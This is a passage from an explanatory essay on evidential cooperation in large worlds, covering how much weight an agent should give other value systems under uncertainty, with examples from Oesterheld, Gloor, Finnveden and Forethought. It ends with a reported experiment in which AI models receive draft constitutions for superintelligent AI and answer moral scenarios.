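By the same reasoning, the agent shouldn't harm widely held values for a smaller gain of her own, such as by taking 4 from others to gain 1 for herself. Avoiding harm may require less knowledge in practice than helping does if, as Finnveden suggested, agents agree more about suffering than about what makes a future good. She needs to know that the values she protects aren't negligibly rare, but she doesn't need to know whether 10% or 40% of agents hold them.

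An agent can sometimes tell which way to adjust the weights without knowing by how much. Oesterheld, who is mainly a utilitarian, points out that utilitarians are at an extreme because they care only about welfare, while most cooperators presumably care about other things too. He concludes that it would be good to persuade utilitarians to take other considerations into account, although he can't say which ones or how much weight they should get.

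### Paying to find out

Learning more about the weights seems to require less prior knowledge than any other option. In the example with three acts, if the suffering reducer found out the true weight before choosing, she could pick the best act and score between 5 and 8. If the research lowered her score by 0.5, her regret would never exceed 0.5, so she would choose research under minimax regret.

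None of the other rules requires her to do the research. Maximin favours the coin, because at a weight of 0.5 the research makes no difference and leaves her with 4.5 rather than 5. Maximality lets her skip the research and do A, which would be slightly better if w were 0.2. E-admissibility forbids the research, since at any single weight she would already know which act was best. This strange result comes from treating each weight in the range as though she were certain of it. If the range consisted of different probability distributions over w, research could be the best option under some of them.

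Oesterheld suggests leaving the problem to better-informed successors. DiGiovanni doubts that this avoids cluelessness, because we don't know how our efforts would affect those successors. Saving money until we know more is easier to defend, but it also affects who has resources later and how they use them.

### When two sides are nearly equal

Oesterheld recommends that cooperators stop acting on any issue where the two sides have roughly equal support or resources. Charities that campaign for and against gun control, like the two donors who disagreed about fox hunting, could give some of their money to aid for poor countries instead.

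An agent doesn't need to know exactly how many people hold each view. Suppose each supporter and opponent of gun control has £1 to give. Each person values £1 spent on their own side's campaign at 1, £1 spent on the opposing campaign at −1, and £1 of aid at 0.3. If a share p of them support gun control and everyone campaigns, the average value per pound for supporters is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If everyone gives to aid instead, supporters do better when p is below 0.65, and opponents do better when p is above 0.35. An agent who is confident that support is between 35% and 65% can therefore recommend aid to both sides.

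But a supporter who stops campaigning gains only if her opponents stop too. If the sides are equal and her choice shifts her opponents' behaviour less than about 54% as much as it shifts her allies', she does better to keep campaigning. Distant agents can't sign an agreement to stop together, as charities can. People on opposite sides of a moral dispute may also be a poor example of agents who think alike.

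### Shared and idiosyncratic concerns

If most agents share some concerns, a cooperator may be able to serve those concerns without knowing how common anyone's other values are. The latest version of this argument is in *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something they all value, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values her own simulations 1,000 times as much as the same amount of the shared good, and doesn't value other people's simulations at all. If everyone switches from simulations to the shared good, each person gives up something she values at 1,000 and gets a million units she values at 1 each, which is a thousand times better by her own standards.

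Everyone on Earth would rather let others support the common concern, but superrational cooperators can't expect to free-ride. Under ECL, one of these people should switch from her personal concern to the common one if, among the agents who would follow her lead, those who share the common concern outnumber those who share her personal one by more than 1,000 to 1. An estimate of "between ten thousand and ten billion to one" is enough for her to switch, because the whole range is above that threshold. However, if one in 500 of the agents who follow her lead shares her personal concern, she should stick to it. The people who wrote the Forethought piece disagree about how closely values and ways of deciding go together, and so about how large this ratio is.

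Oesterheld notes that the argument also assumes each agent's values are a simple weighted sum of shared and idiosyncratic concerns. But most people probably care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches some threshold, so they might refuse to contribute until then. Forethought considers people who spend a fixed fraction of their money on shared goods whatever those goods cost, as many donors seem to. Even if cooperation makes a shared good a million times cheaper for them, they don't spend any more on it.

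People also won't necessarily choose the most widely shared concern. In another Forethought example, a nationalist values benefits to his nation 100 times as much as the universal good. He would rather cooperate with a billion fellow nationalists than with ten billion people in general, because the first option is worth ten times as much to him. People could also share a concern that others find repugnant, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

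Gloor worries more about agents whose concerns are unusual. He imagines Straightforwardists, whose priorities most cooperators share, and Complicatedists, whose priorities are hard to understand and have few supporters. A Straightforwardist may decide that everyone can look for popular causes without thinking too hard, but this appeals to her because those causes are her own. Complicatedists have no such reason, so she can't expect them to do the same. Gloor calls this mistake superrationalizing, which means following a different rule from the one you believe you are following.

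Complicatedists can make the opposite mistake. If they work only on popular causes and never check whether they are well placed to help some rare value system, they have little reason to expect that anyone well placed to help them will check either. Gloor's lottery could help, but only if people obey it. Someone might promise to work for an obscure value system if a die shows six five times in a row, which happens about once in 7,776 attempts. The promise achieves nothing if they would then find an excuse to break it. Gloor tentatively thinks it is safer to work on causes that serve both your own values and many others', though this is bad news for Complicatedists. He isn't convinced that ECL gives humans much practical guidance.

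### How much more should others count?

One could try to calculate how much weight ECL adds to others' values instead of starting from a range for w. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, compares benefiting our own values by x units with benefiting the values of a random distant civilization by 1 unit. He scores how much each civilization's values overlap with ours, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and calls the average f. Without ECL, 1 unit of benefit to a random civilization's values is worth f units to us, so we should choose to benefit that civilization only if x is less than f.

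With ECL, our choice is also evidence about civilizations that face a similar one. If we serve ourselves, they are more likely to serve themselves, which is worth something to us only as far as their values overlap with ours. If we help a random civilization, they are more likely to do that instead, and each such act is worth f to us. Let R be our average influence on civilizations that don't share our values, divided by our average influence on those that do. Finnveden's assumptions then imply that we should help whenever x is less than:

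f + (1 − f) × R

Dividing this by f shows how many times more valuable ECL makes a benefit to a random civilization:

1 + R × (1 − f) / f

Finnveden gives himself a one-third chance of ending up with fairly simple values that a third of evolved civilizations share, and a two-thirds chance of complex values that overlap 10% with theirs. This makes f about 18%. He guesses that R is one third. A benefit to a random civilization then counts for 0.45 rather than 0.18, or about 2.5 times as much. He calls these numbers terrible and suspects that after more thought he would put the multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

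Assuming a high correlation is not enough to reach the top of that range. Even if R were 1, the multiplier could be at most 1/f, which is 5.6 when f is 18%, so a multiplier of 10 requires an overlap of 10% or less. A high multiplier also doesn't mean a high weight. If f were 1% and R one third, ECL would make others' values count 34 times as much, but their final weight would be 0.34, which is lower than in Finnveden's own example. Finnveden notes that his estimate assumes we already care a little about alien values. For a suffering reducer who doesn't care about them at all, the multiplier is undefined and the weight is R.

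The model assumes that other civilizations choose between similar options on similar terms and that everyone within a civilization has the same values. It leaves out civilizations that care only about their own surroundings and those controlled by misaligned AI, although Finnveden argues that including the latter would at most double the value of helping. He feels "pretty clueless" about R. If R could be anything from 0.05 to 1 and f is 18%, the multiplier is anywhere from 1.2 to 5.6. Throughout that range, ECL is a reason to help more, so we can be more confident that we should help more than about how much more.

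None of this shows that helping distant civilizations should be a priority. Finnveden is considering work such as making AI systems treat distant civilizations better even if the systems turn out misaligned, and he doesn't estimate how valuable that would be without ECL.

### A delegate for the cosmos

Another way to deal with an unknown weight is to try several weights and see what changes. The online project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* did this with a parliament of six ethical delegates. Five represented Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist and virtue ethics and the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy. The sixth represented the "cosmic host", an idea from *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), which suggests that the host's preferences or agreements may give rise to norms that a superintelligent AI ought to respect. The project varied this delegate's weight from 0% to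 90%.

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, the main account of the results, describes how each delegate proposed amendments to the 37 clauses of a draft constitution for a superintelligent AI. Language models then combined the amendments into a single document, with the cosmic host at either 10% or 90%. The researcher gave existing AI models these constitutions and 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and myth. In each scenario, the models chose between promoting human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms.

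| Model | Cosmic answers with no constitution | With the 90% constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 7% | 10% |

Gemini's figure fell to about 3% with the 10% constitution. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave fewer cosmic answers with the 90% constitution than with none. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced the retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, moved 12 percentage points towards the cosmic answers rather than 17.

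The researcher also tried a constitution that didn't mention aliens or simulations and kept only abstract reasoning about which policies to adopt. Gemini 3 Pro's cosmic answers rose by 25 points, which suggests that it was responding to more than cosmic vocabulary. But this version also left out a clause that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, and that omission may explain part of the rise. Most tests involved only three runs, and AI models wrote the scenarios and most of the constitutions.

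The experiment shows that a delegate's official weight can be a poor guide to its influence. In a scenario called Empathy Engine, keeping a machine running served the cosmic norms but caused intense suffering to trillions of simulated beings. Several models chose to keep it running when they had no constitution, but switched to reducing suffering under the 90% constitution because of its clause about severe suffering. The experiment can't show how much weight distant agents deserve, since it measures only how models respond to a document.
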